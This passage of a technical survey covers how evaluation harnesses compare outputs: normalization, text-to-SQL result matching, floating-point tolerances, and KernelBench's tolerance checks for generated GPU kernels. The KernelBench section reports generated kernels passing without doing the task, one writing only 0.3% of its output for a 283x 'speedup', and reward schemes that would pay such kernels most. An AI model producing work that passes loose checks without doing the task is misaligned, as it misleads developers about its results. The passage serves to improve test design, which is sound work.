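| Turn tuples into lists | The task only asks for "a pair" | Other code uses the result as a dictionary key, which can't be a list |
| Treat all missing values alike | They all mean "no data" | An empty string is a real answer and differs from no answer |

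Collapsing spaces is safer than deleting them, because deletion makes "1 2" the same as "12". *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of how fast model-written programs run, ignores whitespace and letter case in text outputs such as DNA sequences. That is reasonable for a speed test, but genome files often use lower-case letters to mark repeated stretches, so a task that involves marking them would need a case-sensitive comparator.

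A single normalization step can both hide real differences and create false ones. The tool in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) standardizes line endings, removes trailing whitespace and converts any output that isn't a string into one. In Python, this conversion makes the number 42 the same as the text "42", which could hide a bug. It also makes equal values differ, such as 1 and 1.0, or two dictionaries with the same entries added in a different order.

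Storing the expected outputs can also create differences. JSON, a common file format, has no tuples, so a stored tuple is read back as a list, and in Python the list [1, 2] does not equal the tuple (1, 2). A correct candidate that returns the same tuple as the reference would then fail. NaN, Python's value for an undefined number, does not equal itself, so a plain comparison can also reject the reference's own output.

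Converting outputs to a canonical form can't reproduce a tolerance. *PerfArena* lets an image differ from the reference image in up to 16 bytes, so two acceptable images can differ from each other in 32. If both had the same canonical form as the reference image, they would also count as equal to each other, even though they differ by more than the tolerance. For the same reason, rounding can't replace a numerical tolerance.

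### Comparing the results of database queries

Normalization matters most in text-to-SQL, where a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The harness runs the model's query and a human-written reference query on the same database and compares the result tables. Suppose the question is "What did each client spend, highest first?" and the reference returns Ana 90, Ben 90, Cy 70. No simple comparator judges all four of these candidates correctly.

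| Candidate's rows | Right verdict | Rows as a set | Duplicates counted, order ignored | Exact comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben 90, Ana 90, Cy 70 | Accept, since Ana and Ben tie | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Cy 70, Ana 90, Ben 90 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Ana 90, Ana 90, Ben 90, Cy 70 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 90 Ana, 90 Ben, 70 Cy | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

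The two best-known benchmarks treat duplicate rows differently. BIRD's official script compares rows as a set, which ignores duplicates, while Spider's test-suite script counts them. *ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured the effect by regrading existing answers to 1,532 BIRD questions. Counting duplicates lowered the scores of one recent system, run with three models, by 5.81 to 6.79 percentage points. Two older systems lost 5.22 and 3.39 points.

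Not all of these points were false acceptances, because many questions don't settle whether duplicates matter. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) gives the example "What ages do people have?". About 7% of the reference queries in Spider's test set remove duplicates with the keyword DISTINCT, but very few of the corresponding questions explicitly ask for this. When Zhou and Lin added DISTINCT to queries whose results were at least 80% repeated rows, 30 queries began to match the reference, but eight that had matched with their repeated rows stopped matching.

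*UniQL* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark that counts duplicates and checks the order where the query specifies one. But developers who want scores comparable with BIRD's leaderboard must use its rule, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) does for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

#### Order and ties

In SQL, ORDER BY sorts the rows and LIMIT keeps only the first few. Suppose the question is "Which client spent the most?" and Ana and Ben are tied. If the reference query sorts by spending and keeps one row, the database may return either client. A candidate that returns the other one is right, but all three simple comparators reject it. A query could also return both clients. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a BIRD question about the country with the smallest population, where one reasonable query returns every tied country and another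 returns only one.

*Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (Royer, Oester and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with a comparator called DF-Match. It first uses a model to classify whether the question calls for a ranking. If it does, DF-Match runs an extra query to get the values by which the reference sorted its rows. Rows with equal values may swap places, so Ana and Ben can come in either order but Cy must come last. If LIMIT keeps only some of the tied rows, another query finds every row that the database could have kept, and DF-Match accepts any of them.

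Royer and colleagues sampled 103 cases where DF-Match and BIRD's rule disagreed, and a human annotator sided with DF-Match in 99 of them. Two of the researchers did the annotation, and only one judged each case, so this isn't very strong evidence. A better test was to convert BIRD's reference queries into another format and back, which should leave their results unchanged. BIRD's rule accepted 83.1% of the converted queries and DF-Match accepted 97.1%, which suggests that BIRD's rule often rejects correct queries. Royer and colleagues attribute these rejections to ties and changes in row order, although under BIRD's rule a change in order matters only if it affects which rows the query returns.

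They also say that DF-Match never accepts a wrong result if the model classifies the question correctly, but that holds only if duplicates don't matter. For unordered questions, which make up 86.6% of BIRD, DF-Match ignores how many times a row appears, so it can miss the errors that Zhou and Lin looked for.

#### Columns

According to *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), BIRD requires the columns to be in the reference's order and Spider doesn't. BIRD's script compares whole rows, so "Ana, 90" doesn't match "90, Ana", although Renggli and colleagues describe BIRD as ignoring column order.

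Ignoring column order is usually fair, since questions rarely specify it. But if a question asks for the home and away scores of a match, a comparator that matches columns by their contents will accept 2–1 when the correct answer is 1–2. Comparing all the values as a single set is worse, because it would also accept a table that gave Ana 70 and Ben 90 when Ana spent 90 and Ben 70.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) describes a harness that grades every query with a strict comparator, then with one that ignores column order, and then with one that also allows extra columns. The differences between the three scores show how many queries fail because of column order and how many fail because of extra columns, though someone still has to decide whether those failures are fair.

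#### Editing the queries instead of the results

The default test in *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) removes DISTINCT and ROUND from both queries before running them, so it can't detect whether a candidate rounded its answer as the question asked. The test may also reject correct queries. Suppose the reference selects three different cities with DISTINCT and LIMIT 3. Without DISTINCT, it might return Paris, Paris and Rome, while a correct candidate that removes duplicates in another way still returns Paris, Rome and Oslo.

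*ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) rewrites queries more carefully and compares the rewritten queries without running them. It treats DISTINCT as redundant only if the database guarantees that the column has no repeated values, and treats a quoted number such as '42' as the same as 42 only if it doesn't start with a zero. The paper reports that the two usual methods, which compare either the results or the clauses of the queries, have false acceptance rates of up to 23.0% and false rejection rates of up to 28.9%. ETM's highest rates were 0.3% and 2.7%.

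### Agreement by chance on one database

Two different queries can return the same table because of what the database happens to contain. Ascoli and colleagues give the example of a query for the names of all dogs and one for the names of dogs under ten, which return the same results on any database without dogs aged ten or older. No comparator can fix this, because the results are the same. The database is the test input, and the harness has run the queries on only one database.

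BIRD's databases average about 549,000 rows, compared with 2,000 in Spider. *CodeS* (2024) argues that this size makes a wrong query unlikely to match the reference by chance. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on ten text-to-SQL systems. For each query that had passed, a solver searched for a database with at most five rows per table on which the query and the reference gave different results. When the solver found one, it usually did so within seconds. The top system's score fell from 71.32% to 57.82%, which moved it to fourth place, and the other scores fell by 10 to 14 points.

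However, when Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 cases where the top system differed from the reference, they found the generated query at fault in only 26%. Another 10% came from ambiguous questions, and most of the rest from faulty references. If the sample is typical, wrong queries account for about 3.5 of the 13.5 points the top system lost.

One of the faulty references was for a question about patients with an abnormal protein level. It was meant to exclude the test results '-' and '+-', but its condition was `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats '+-' on its own as false, so the query excluded only '-'. On BIRD's database, this query and a correct one returned the same date of birth.

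### Why valid paths have no canonical form

A canonical form works only if you can tell whether two outputs count as the same without looking at the input. Suppose the task is to print any path from A to D that visits every point once. If the map has roads A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D and C–D, then A B C D and A C B D are both right. If it has only the roads A–B, B–C and C–D, A B C D is still right, but A C B D is wrong because no road joins A and C.

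No choice of n works for both maps, because n takes only the printed path as input, not the map. If n gives both paths the same form, the harness accepts a wrong path on the second map. If n gives them different forms, the harness rejects a correct path on the first map whenever the reference prints the other one.

*PerfArena* lists graph paths among the outputs it checks with an "order-insensitive validator". A validator that only sorted the points would accept A C B D on both maps. The correctness verdicts that *PerfArena* reports for these tasks come from the judge of LeetCode, the site that published the problems.

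If n could also read the map, it could replace every valid path with the word "valid", but it would then have to decide whether each path is valid, which makes it a checker. DF-Match does something similar with tied clients. A result that contains only the name "Ben" doesn't show whether Ben spent as much as Ana, so DF-Match has to look that up in the database.

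## How floating-point tolerances work

Two correct programs can return slightly different numbers for the same input, because computers round most results of arithmetic with fractions. A harness that compares such numbers needs a tolerance, the largest difference it accepts. The harness rejects correct candidates if the tolerance is too small and accepts wrong ones if it is too large.

### Why correct programs disagree

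A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FP32, the usual 32-bit format, has 24 significant digits. That covers every whole number up to about 16.8 million, but near 100,000,000 FP32 has only every eighth whole number. In FP32, therefore,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

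In the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000. Any two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can produce different results for this reason, though the difference is usually much smaller.

FP32 can't represent 0.1 exactly. Dawson (2012), in *In-depth*, calculates ten times the FP32 value in three ways. Adding ten copies of it gives 1.00000012, multiplying it by ten in FP32 gives exactly 1, and multiplying it by ten in 64-bit arithmetic gives 1.000000015.

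Most processors follow a standard called IEEE 754. As Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) explain in *Floating-point arithmetic*, it requires each basic operation to return the exact result, rounded to the format. If the format has p significant digits, rounding to the nearest number changes a result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻ᵖ of its size, which is called the unit roundoff. (Results very close to zero can lose more.)

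| Format | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits. BF16 is less precise than FP16 but has almost the same range as FP32, and training neural networks seems to depend more on range than on precision.

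### How large the error can get

Suppose a program adds n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which takes n − 1 additions. Each addition is off by at most a fraction u of the running total, and the running total is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The error of the final sum is therefore at most

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

in whatever order the program adds the numbers. (This ignores the effect of rounding errors on later rounding errors, which is tiny as long as n × u is small.)

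The bound depends on the size of the inputs, and the answer may be much smaller than they are. For 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, the bound is about 24, although the right answer is 1. When a program subtracts two rounded numbers that are nearly equal, their leading digits cancel and mostly the rounding errors remain. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* calls this catastrophic cancellation.

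One of Goldberg's examples is x² − y², which is usually more accurate when written as (x − y)(x + y). Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, x is 3.34 and y is 3.33. In the first form, the squares round to 11.2 and 11.1, and the result is 0.1. The second form multiplies 0.01 by 6.67 and gives 0.0667, the exact answer. Both forms correctly implement the same formula, but the first result is 50% larger than the second.

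Some problems are ill-conditioned, meaning that a small change in the input causes a large change in the exact answer, whichever formula a program uses. If x were 3.345 instead of 3.34, an increase of 0.15%, the exact answer would rise by 50%, from 0.0667 to about 0.1001. If two programs round x differently when they read it in, their answers will differ even if all the later arithmetic is exact.

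### The standard test

Most harnesses use a test with two tolerances. If a is the candidate's number and b is the reference's, the candidate passes when

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount, while the relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the reference's number. Using only rtol would require an exact match when the reference's number is 0, and using only atol would be too strict for large numbers or too loose for small ones.

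NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, has a default rtol of 10⁻⁵ and a default atol of 10⁻⁸. The two terms are equal when |b| is 0.001. For smaller values atol matters more, and for larger ones rtol does.

| Reference's number b | Difference allowed | As a share of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | – |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00000001 | 1,000% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
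| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |

With these defaults, 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ count as close, although one is twice the other. NumPy's documentation warns about this. The defaults are mostly a matter of habit. According to the forum thread *What is the mathematical terms or idea for torch.isclose?*, PyTorch, a machine-learning library, took them from NumPy, which has had them since about the start of its code history.

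Python's own `math.isclose` has a default absolute tolerance of 0. Barker (2015) proposed the function in *PEP 485* and argues that no other default suits every task. With a default of 0, a comparison with zero fails the first time, and the programmer has to choose a tolerance. With NumPy's default, a test on very small numbers might pass for years without testing anything. Barker also uses the larger of the relative and absolute tolerances instead of their sum, because adding them allows about twice the expected difference when they are similar in size.

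The standard test is also asymmetric, because only b appears on the right-hand side. With atol = 0 and rtol = 0.1, a candidate output of 9 passes against a reference of 10, but an output of 10 fails against a reference of 9. It is easy to swap the two arguments by mistake. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that puts the reference first, so the tolerance grows with the candidate's output. This hardly matters for finite numbers and small tolerances. If the reference returns 100 and rtol is 0.01, the right order accepts 99 to 101 and the wrong order accepts 99.01 to 101.01.

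### Counting steps between numbers

Another comparator counts how many representable numbers apart two outputs are. Programmers call each step a ULP, for "unit in the last place". Dawson shows that you can quickly count the steps between two FP32 numbers with the same sign by reading their bits as integers and subtracting. Steps are larger for larger numbers, so a limit of four steps works much like a relative tolerance. The two aren't quite the same because the step size doubles at each power of two. For example, the step just above 1 is twice as large as the one just below it.

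Counting steps is misleading near zero because the steps there are extremely small. In FP32, adding 0.1 ten times and subtracting 1 can give 0.00000012 instead of 0. That is a good result for FP32, but it is 872,415,232 steps from zero. Dawson suggests accepting any difference below an absolute tolerance, in addition to the step limit, and scaling that tolerance to the numbers that went into the calculation. At the other end of the range, the largest finite number is one step from infinity, so a limit of one step would accept a candidate that overflowed.

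A bug can go undetected even when the limit is one step. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) studied GPU programs that multiply 8-bit whole numbers, add up the products exactly, multiply each total by two scale factors and round the result to BF16. Chen deliberately introduced five faults into the scaling and rounding, such as rounding once too often. None of them moved an output by more than one step, and four of the five passed every check. A limit smaller than one step would have rejected legitimate rounding differences, so no limit could have separated the faults from correct results.

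### Measuring the error of the whole output

When the output is a long list or a matrix, a harness can measure the total error instead of testing each number. The relative Frobenius error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, divided by the square root of the sum of the reference's squared values. Agarwal and colleagues require this error to be below 2% and the largest single difference to be below 5% of the largest number in the reference's output.

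These measures don't need a separate rule for outputs that are zero. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier used relative error, replacing very small denominators with 10⁻¹², and three correct programs appeared to have relative errors of 10¹¹. If the reference value is 0, a difference of only 0.1 produces an error that large.

However, an average can hide a single bad number. If all 10,000 outputs should be 1 and one of them is 2, the relative Frobenius error is only 1%. The limit on the largest difference would catch this. But suppose the correct outputs are 1,000 and 0.001, and the candidate returns 1,000 and 10. Both measures give about 1%, so the candidate passes, although its second number is 10,000 times the correct value. That may just be rounding error if the second number is a small remainder left after large terms cancel, but it is a serious bug if the number is a drug dose.

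### Why closeness doesn't carry over

Closeness within a tolerance, unlike equality, is not transitive. If the absolute tolerance is 0.05 and three programs return 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08, the first two results are close and so are the last two, but 1.00 and 1.08 aren't.

Two candidate outputs can both pass against a reference output of 1.04 and still fail against each other. If three references produced these outputs, voting among them would be ambiguous, because 1.04 could form a majority with either of the other two. If developers repeatedly replace the reference with a faster program that passed against it, the outputs can drift a little further each time.

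This is why a canonical form can't replace a tolerance. Small steps connect any two numbers, so every number would need the same form.

People often try to avoid tolerances by rounding both outputs and requiring an exact match. This fails when two nearly equal numbers lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Rounded to two decimals, 0.1249999 becomes 0.12 and 0.1250001 becomes 0.13, although they differ by only 0.0000002. Rounding can also hide larger differences, since 0.1151 and 0.1249 differ by 0.0098 but both become 0.12.

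Rounding numbers before comparing them often causes false mismatches in long outputs. If two correct programs' results differ by 0.000001 and the harness rounds to two decimals, the chance that a given pair of numbers rounds differently is about 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. With 10,000 numbers in the output, the chance of at least one mismatch is about 63%.

Chen compared two correct GPU programs that show the same effect. They start from identical whole-number totals and differ only in how they scale them. Their outputs were rounded to BF16, which keeps just eight binary digits, yet they matched completely in only 8 of 196 layers of a language model. After Chen converted the model to power-of-two scale factors, they matched in all 196. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent, so the programs no longer differed before the final rounding. When a task allows such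 a change, requiring identical outputs is better than any tolerance.

Rounding the difference is safer than rounding the outputs. Python's `assertAlmostEqual` subtracts the two numbers, rounds the result to seven decimal places and checks that it is zero. Barker points out that this is an absolute tolerance.

### When the reference is less accurate than the candidate

The reference makes rounding errors too, so a candidate can fail because it is more accurate. Suppose the task is to add 4,096 ones in FP16. A reference that adds them one at a time never gets past 2,048, because the next number in FP16 is 2,050 and the computer rounds 2,049 back down. A candidate that adds the ones in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on, returns 4,096. It would fail under any reasonable tolerance, while a candidate that copied the reference's loop would pass.

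The fix is to calculate the answer, t, in higher precision and compare both programs' outputs with it. The harness accepts the candidate's output, c, if |c − t| is within the tolerance. It also measures |r − t|, where r is the reference's output, as a positive control. If the reference fails as well, either the tolerance is too strict or the reference is too inaccurate to use.

Some harnesses instead accept a candidate whose error is at most, say, twice the reference's. This adapts to hard inputs, but it needs a minimum tolerance. Otherwise, any inexact candidate would fail on an input where the reference happens to be exactly right.

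Both programs also need the same inputs. Shah and Shrestha judge FP16 programs against an FP32 calculation, but they round the inputs to FP16 before running either. Otherwise, the candidate's measured error would include the effect of rounding its inputs, which could be large in an ill-conditioned problem.

A higher-precision calculation is still an approximation, but FP64's unit roundoff is about 500 million times smaller than FP32's, so the error in an FP64 result rarely matters. Higher precision won't fix a reference that uses the wrong formula, because it reduces only rounding error.

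### From an error bound to a tolerance

Suppose the task is to add 10,000 numbers in FP32, and the harness draws them evenly from between −1 and 1. Their absolute values add up to about 5,000. The worst-case error is then

9,999 × 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ × 5,000 ≈ 3.

If the harness compares the candidate with an FP64 sum, a tolerance of 3 will never reject a correct program. If it compares two FP32 programs, it needs a tolerance of 6, because the two sums may be off by up to 3 in opposite directions. But both tolerances are too loose to catch a candidate that skips one of the numbers, since that changes the sum by at most 1.

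The worst case requires every rounding error to be as large as possible and to point in the same direction. Errors usually go both ways and partly cancel, so their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of additions. Replacing 9,999 by its square root, about 100, gives

100 × 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ × 5,000 ≈ 0.03.

With a tolerance of 0.03, the harness would catch the skipped number unless it lay within 0.03 of zero, as 3% of the numbers do. Running a few more lists would almost certainly expose the bug. The actual rounding errors should be smaller than the tolerance, around 0.0001, because the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel, which keeps the running total near 50 instead of 5,000. A developer could confirm this by running several correct programs that add the numbers in different orders, then lower the tolerance to perhaps 0.001.

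The square-root rule can underestimate the error. For the sum of 4,096 ones in FP16, it predicts an error of about 128, but the loop that got stuck was off by 2,048 because it rounded down every time.

In this example the tolerance should be entirely absolute, because the error depends on the inputs and hardly at all on the final sum. NumPy's defaults would allow a difference of about 0.0005 when the sum is 50, which is enough. But they would allow less than 0.0001 when the sum is within 10 of zero. That happens for about one list in seven, and a correct program could easily fail on those lists.

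Shah and Shrestha use a similar rule, atol ≈ 4 × ε × √N × scale, where N is the number of terms, ε is the relative precision of the format and scale is the typical size of the values. In their test of reordered sums, the threshold was 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, well above a correct program's error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and well below a wrong program's error of 2.4 × 10⁻³. In a deliberately relaxed test, the wrong program's error was only 1.2 times the threshold.

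Another approach is to fit the tolerance to measured errors. Shah and Shrestha describe a method that multiplies the 95th percentile of the errors from correct runs by 1.5. It caught 82.4% of faulty programs, compared with 73.2% for a looser fixed tolerance, but it also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct programs, while the looser tolerance rejected none. Fitting requires programs already known to be correct, whereas a derived tolerance works for a new task. Doing both is sensible, because a large gap between the derived and measured errors often means the derivation contains a mistake.

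### Small errors that change a decision

A tolerance only helps if small errors stay small. Suppose a program adds up ten costs of 0.1 and prints "over budget" if the total exceeds 1. In FP32, repeated addition gives 1.00000012, so the program prints the warning, but multiplying 0.1 by 10 gives exactly 1, so it doesn't. No tolerance on the output can help, because the outputs now differ by a whole message. Rounding down to a whole number, sorting, and stopping a loop when the error is small enough can all cause the same problem.

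The same is true of argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. Classifiers use it to choose the label with the highest score, so a tiny error can change the label when two scores are nearly tied. Wang, Ni and colleagues swapped generated GPU programs into real models. When at most 1% of the outputs changed, 95.5% of the changes were on the 11.3% of inputs where the top two probabilities differed by less than 0.05.

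If possible, the harness should compare the scores before the program chooses a label. If it only has access to the chosen label, it needs a checker that calculates the scores in higher precision and accepts any label whose score is within 2e of the highest, where e is the largest possible error in each of the candidate's scores. The margin is 2e because the candidate's score for its chosen label could be e too high and its score for the true best label e too low. With true scores of 0.50000, 0.49999 and 0.2, and e = 0.00001, the checker would accept either of the first two labels and reject the third.

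Avoiding near ties in the test inputs is simpler, but if the task specifies how to break exact ties, the harness then can't detect a candidate that breaks them wrongly.

### Infinities and NaN

Floating-point formats also include positive and negative infinity, for results that are too large, and NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results such as 0/0. The standard formula mishandles these values in ways that depend on how the programmer writes it. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a harness that accepts when the difference is within the tolerance will reject NaN, while one that rejects only when the difference exceeds the tolerance will accept it.

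| Reference b | Candidate a | Accept if \|a − b\| ≤ tolerance | Reject only if \|a − b\| > tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | NaN | Rejects | Accepts |
| NaN | 5 | Rejects | Accepts |
| NaN | NaN | Rejects | Accepts |
| ∞ | ∞ | Rejects, since ∞ − ∞ is NaN | Accepts |
| ∞ | 5 | Accepts, since the tolerance is also ∞ | Accepts |
| 5 | ∞ | Rejects | Rejects |

Both versions wrongly accept 5 when the reference returns infinity, because rtol × ∞ is infinite. If the programmer also swaps a and b, the results in the last two rows swap, and a candidate can pass any test where the reference returns a finite value by returning infinity.

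Library functions handle infinities and NaNs separately from finite numbers. In NumPy, infinities match only if they are in the same place and have the same sign, and NaNs match only if the programmer sets `equal_nan=True`. Barker's function never treats NaN as close to anything, including another NaN. This is reasonable for a general function, but a harness needs to treat two NaNs as matching if NaN is the right answer.

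A good harness checks that NaNs and infinities appear in the same positions in both outputs, then applies the tolerance to the remaining numbers. Shah and Shrestha test this by putting NaNs and infinities at known places in the input. Programs can easily differ in how they handle these values. In Python, `max(0.0, nan)` returns 0, while `max(nan, 0.0)` returns NaN, so swapping the two arguments can remove a NaN from the output.

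The reference may also have infinities in the wrong places. Suppose the task is to average 60,000 and 60,000 in FP16. A reference that adds first returns infinity, because the sum of 120,000 exceeds FP16's limit of 65,504. A candidate that halves each number first correctly returns 60,000. A higher-precision calculation would show that the candidate is right, but the harness should convert the higher-precision result to FP16 before comparing, because if the right answer were 100,000, infinity would be the correct FP16 output.

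## What tolerances let through in generated GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor, usually to carry out one operation in a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch includes kernels for common operations, but a kernel written for one operation and input size can be faster. KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a language model receives a short PyTorch program and has to write a kernel that computes the same thing in less time. In 100 of the tasks the program is a single operation, in another 100 it is a chain of operations, and in the other 50 it is a whole neural network.

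KernelBench uses the PyTorch program as the reference. Its harness runs the reference and the generated program on five sets of random inputs, all of one fixed size and usually with values between 0 and 1, and compares the outputs. It applies the standard test with the same number for the absolute and relative tolerances, 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. Wang, Ni and colleagues point out that KernelBench's developers chose these values empirically, with little evidence of how errors that large affect a neural network.

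Developers also use such comparisons as rewards. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 with a reward of 0 for any kernel with an output 0.001 or more away from the reference's. A kernel that passes earns

σ(1 + s − 1.8),

where s is its speedup over PyTorch's own compiler and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A kernel as fast as the compiler's earns 0.55, and one twice as fast earns 0.77. After training, GPT-5 solved 77.0% of an extended KernelBench on the first attempt, up from 43.7%.

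*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each passing kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup, with no upper limit. A wrong kernel that passes while skipping most of the work can therefore earn a higher reward than any correct one.

### A softmax that returns zeros

Agarwal and colleagues examined 60 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks and found that an output of all zeros passes four of them in BF16 and two in FP32.

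| Task | Largest value in the right answer | Do zeros pass in FP32? | Do zeros pass in BF16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Dividing by the Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| Scaling to length 1 | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Softmax takes the exponential of each number in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The rows in this task have 393,216 elements, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.718 and average 1.718. The largest output is therefore about 2.718/1.718 = 1.58 times the average, or 0.000004. A kernel that returns 0 everywhere is never off by more than that, which is within the tolerance, since the tolerance is 25 times as large in FP32 and 2,500 times as large in BF16.

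Two generated kernels passed the check for this task without doing the task. One applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 elements instead of whole rows. Each row has 384 chunks, so the outputs for a row added up to 384 instead of 1. Each output was hundreds of times too large, but it was still only about 0.001, which is within 0.01 of the right answer. This kernel was 1.741 times as fast as PyTorch, and Agarwal and colleagues believed for two days that it was their best result.

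The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because no GPU could move the data that quickly. KernelBench's check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to existing libraries, which neither made. Nobody had trained the models to exploit the test. Kevin's formula would have given the kernel with the 283 speedup a score of 283.3, compared with 1.3 for a correct kernel that only matched PyTorch's speed.

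Tehrani and colleagues also use an absolute tolerance. For inputs between 0 and 1, it would accept all zeros for any softmax row longer than about 1,600 elements. They removed tasks from their evaluation set that a constant output could solve, and they have GPT-5 look for cheating in every kernel that reaches the last stage of checking. But the training tasks came from public code, and a zero-filled softmax could pass if GPT-5 missed it.

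### Measuring errors relative to the answer

Agarwal and colleagues propose three checks that don't depend on the scale of the outputs. The first is the pair of relative limits described earlier, 2% for the whole output and 5% for any single error. A tensor of zeros always fails this check, because its relative Frobenius error is 100% whatever the task. The second compares the share of the output that the kernel has filled in with the nonzero share of the reference's output. The third tests a property that the operation guarantees, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

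They say that any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. That seems wrong for the second check, because the kernel that worked in chunks filled its whole output. Checking the row sums would have caught both, but it would miss a kernel that wrote 1/393,216 in every position. That kernel's relative Frobenius error would be about 28%, so the first check would reject it. The relative limits are therefore the most important of the three checks, and the other two take little effort to add.

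Choosing inputs that give larger outputs also helps. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 tasks of their own, and the largest output in one task was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the BF16 tolerance. They changed the starting values, and the largest output in every task is now at least 38.9 times the tolerance. This wouldn't work for the long softmax, where the outputs must add up to 1 and so are tiny unless a few inputs are much larger than the rest.

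### Accepted kernels inside real models

Kernel errors that are small compared with the kernel's outputs can also affect the neural network that uses it. Wang, Ni and colleagues tested 1,160 published kernels that pass KernelBench's test in 13 existing models, which answer questions, classify images or transcribe speech. In each trial, they used a kernel to replace one operation wherever it occurred in a model, then compared the model's outputs with the original model's on the same inputs. Of the 2,739 replacements, 55.28% changed at least one output, and 41.66% turned at least one right answer into a wrong one.

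Most of the effects were small. The median replacement changed 0.07% of a model's outputs, and accuracy stayed within 0.5 percentage points in 94.7% of trials. In the other trials, accuracy fell in 121 and rose in 24, and 11 replacements lowered it by more than 50 points. In the worst case, the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, a Google language model, fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

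Guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25%, so slightly inaccurate output scores can't explain a result of 5.5%. Wang, Ni and colleagues investigated a similar drop in the same model by testing three kernels for its last layer. All three had passed the same test, but two produced infinite or undefined scores on 840 of 1,000 questions, which left the model without a valid answer. The third changed no answers. The two bad kernels probably have a bug that KernelBench's inputs don't trigger, and a tighter tolerance wouldn't have exposed it.

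Another large drop, in the image classifier ConvNeXT, is harder to explain. Two of three kernels for the same operation lowered accuracy by about 52 points. All three calculate the same sums, and the main visible difference is how they divide rows and columns among the GPU's threads. In a run with one of the bad kernels, the first difference from the reference averaged 0.00000015, which is ordinary rounding. By the end, the model's scores were off by 0.8 on average. Wang, Ni and colleagues don't identify where the error grew.

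They also added random errors of a chosen size to the reference kernels' outputs. The table shows the results of adding errors of up to 0.01, KernelBench's absolute tolerance for FP16, to one operation at a time in Gemma-4-12B.

| Operation | Right answers turned wrong | Change in MMLU accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after attention | 53.0% | −47.0 |
| Softmax within attention | 12.8% | −7.9 |
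| Linear layers | 1.9% | −1.2 |
| Last layer | 0.0% | 0.0 |

An error of 0.01 ruins the model in one place and makes no difference in another, so no single tolerance can reflect how much an error matters.

However, the study doesn't show that a tighter tolerance would keep a model's outputs the same. Wang, Ni and colleagues never varied the tolerance, and they say they haven't established a safe value. Some models are also so sensitive that almost any numerical difference changes some of their outputs. In one speech recognition test in BF16, errors of at most 0.0000001, or 1/100,000 of KernelBench's tolerance, changed 34% of the transcripts, while errors ten times as large changed 28.5%.

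Correct kernels that round differently would presumably change some outputs too, so the 55.28% figure is weak evidence of how many kernels are bad. A positive control would have helped, such as replacing each operation with a known-correct kernel that adds numbers in a different order. The large drops in accuracy are much better evidence of faults.

Some harnesses test each kernel inside the software that will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) has 31 tasks built from changes developers made to real AI frameworks. Its harness runs unit tests on the kernel, then installs it in the framework and measures a model's accuracy and speed. The generated kernels preserved accuracy in 47.65% of cases, though we can't tell from this how many of the others would have passed a test like KernelBench's. Such a harness measures what users care about, but it takes longer to run, and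 a kernel that preserves accuracy in one model may reduce it in another. Someone also has to set another tolerance, for how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable.

### Allowing for a different order of addition

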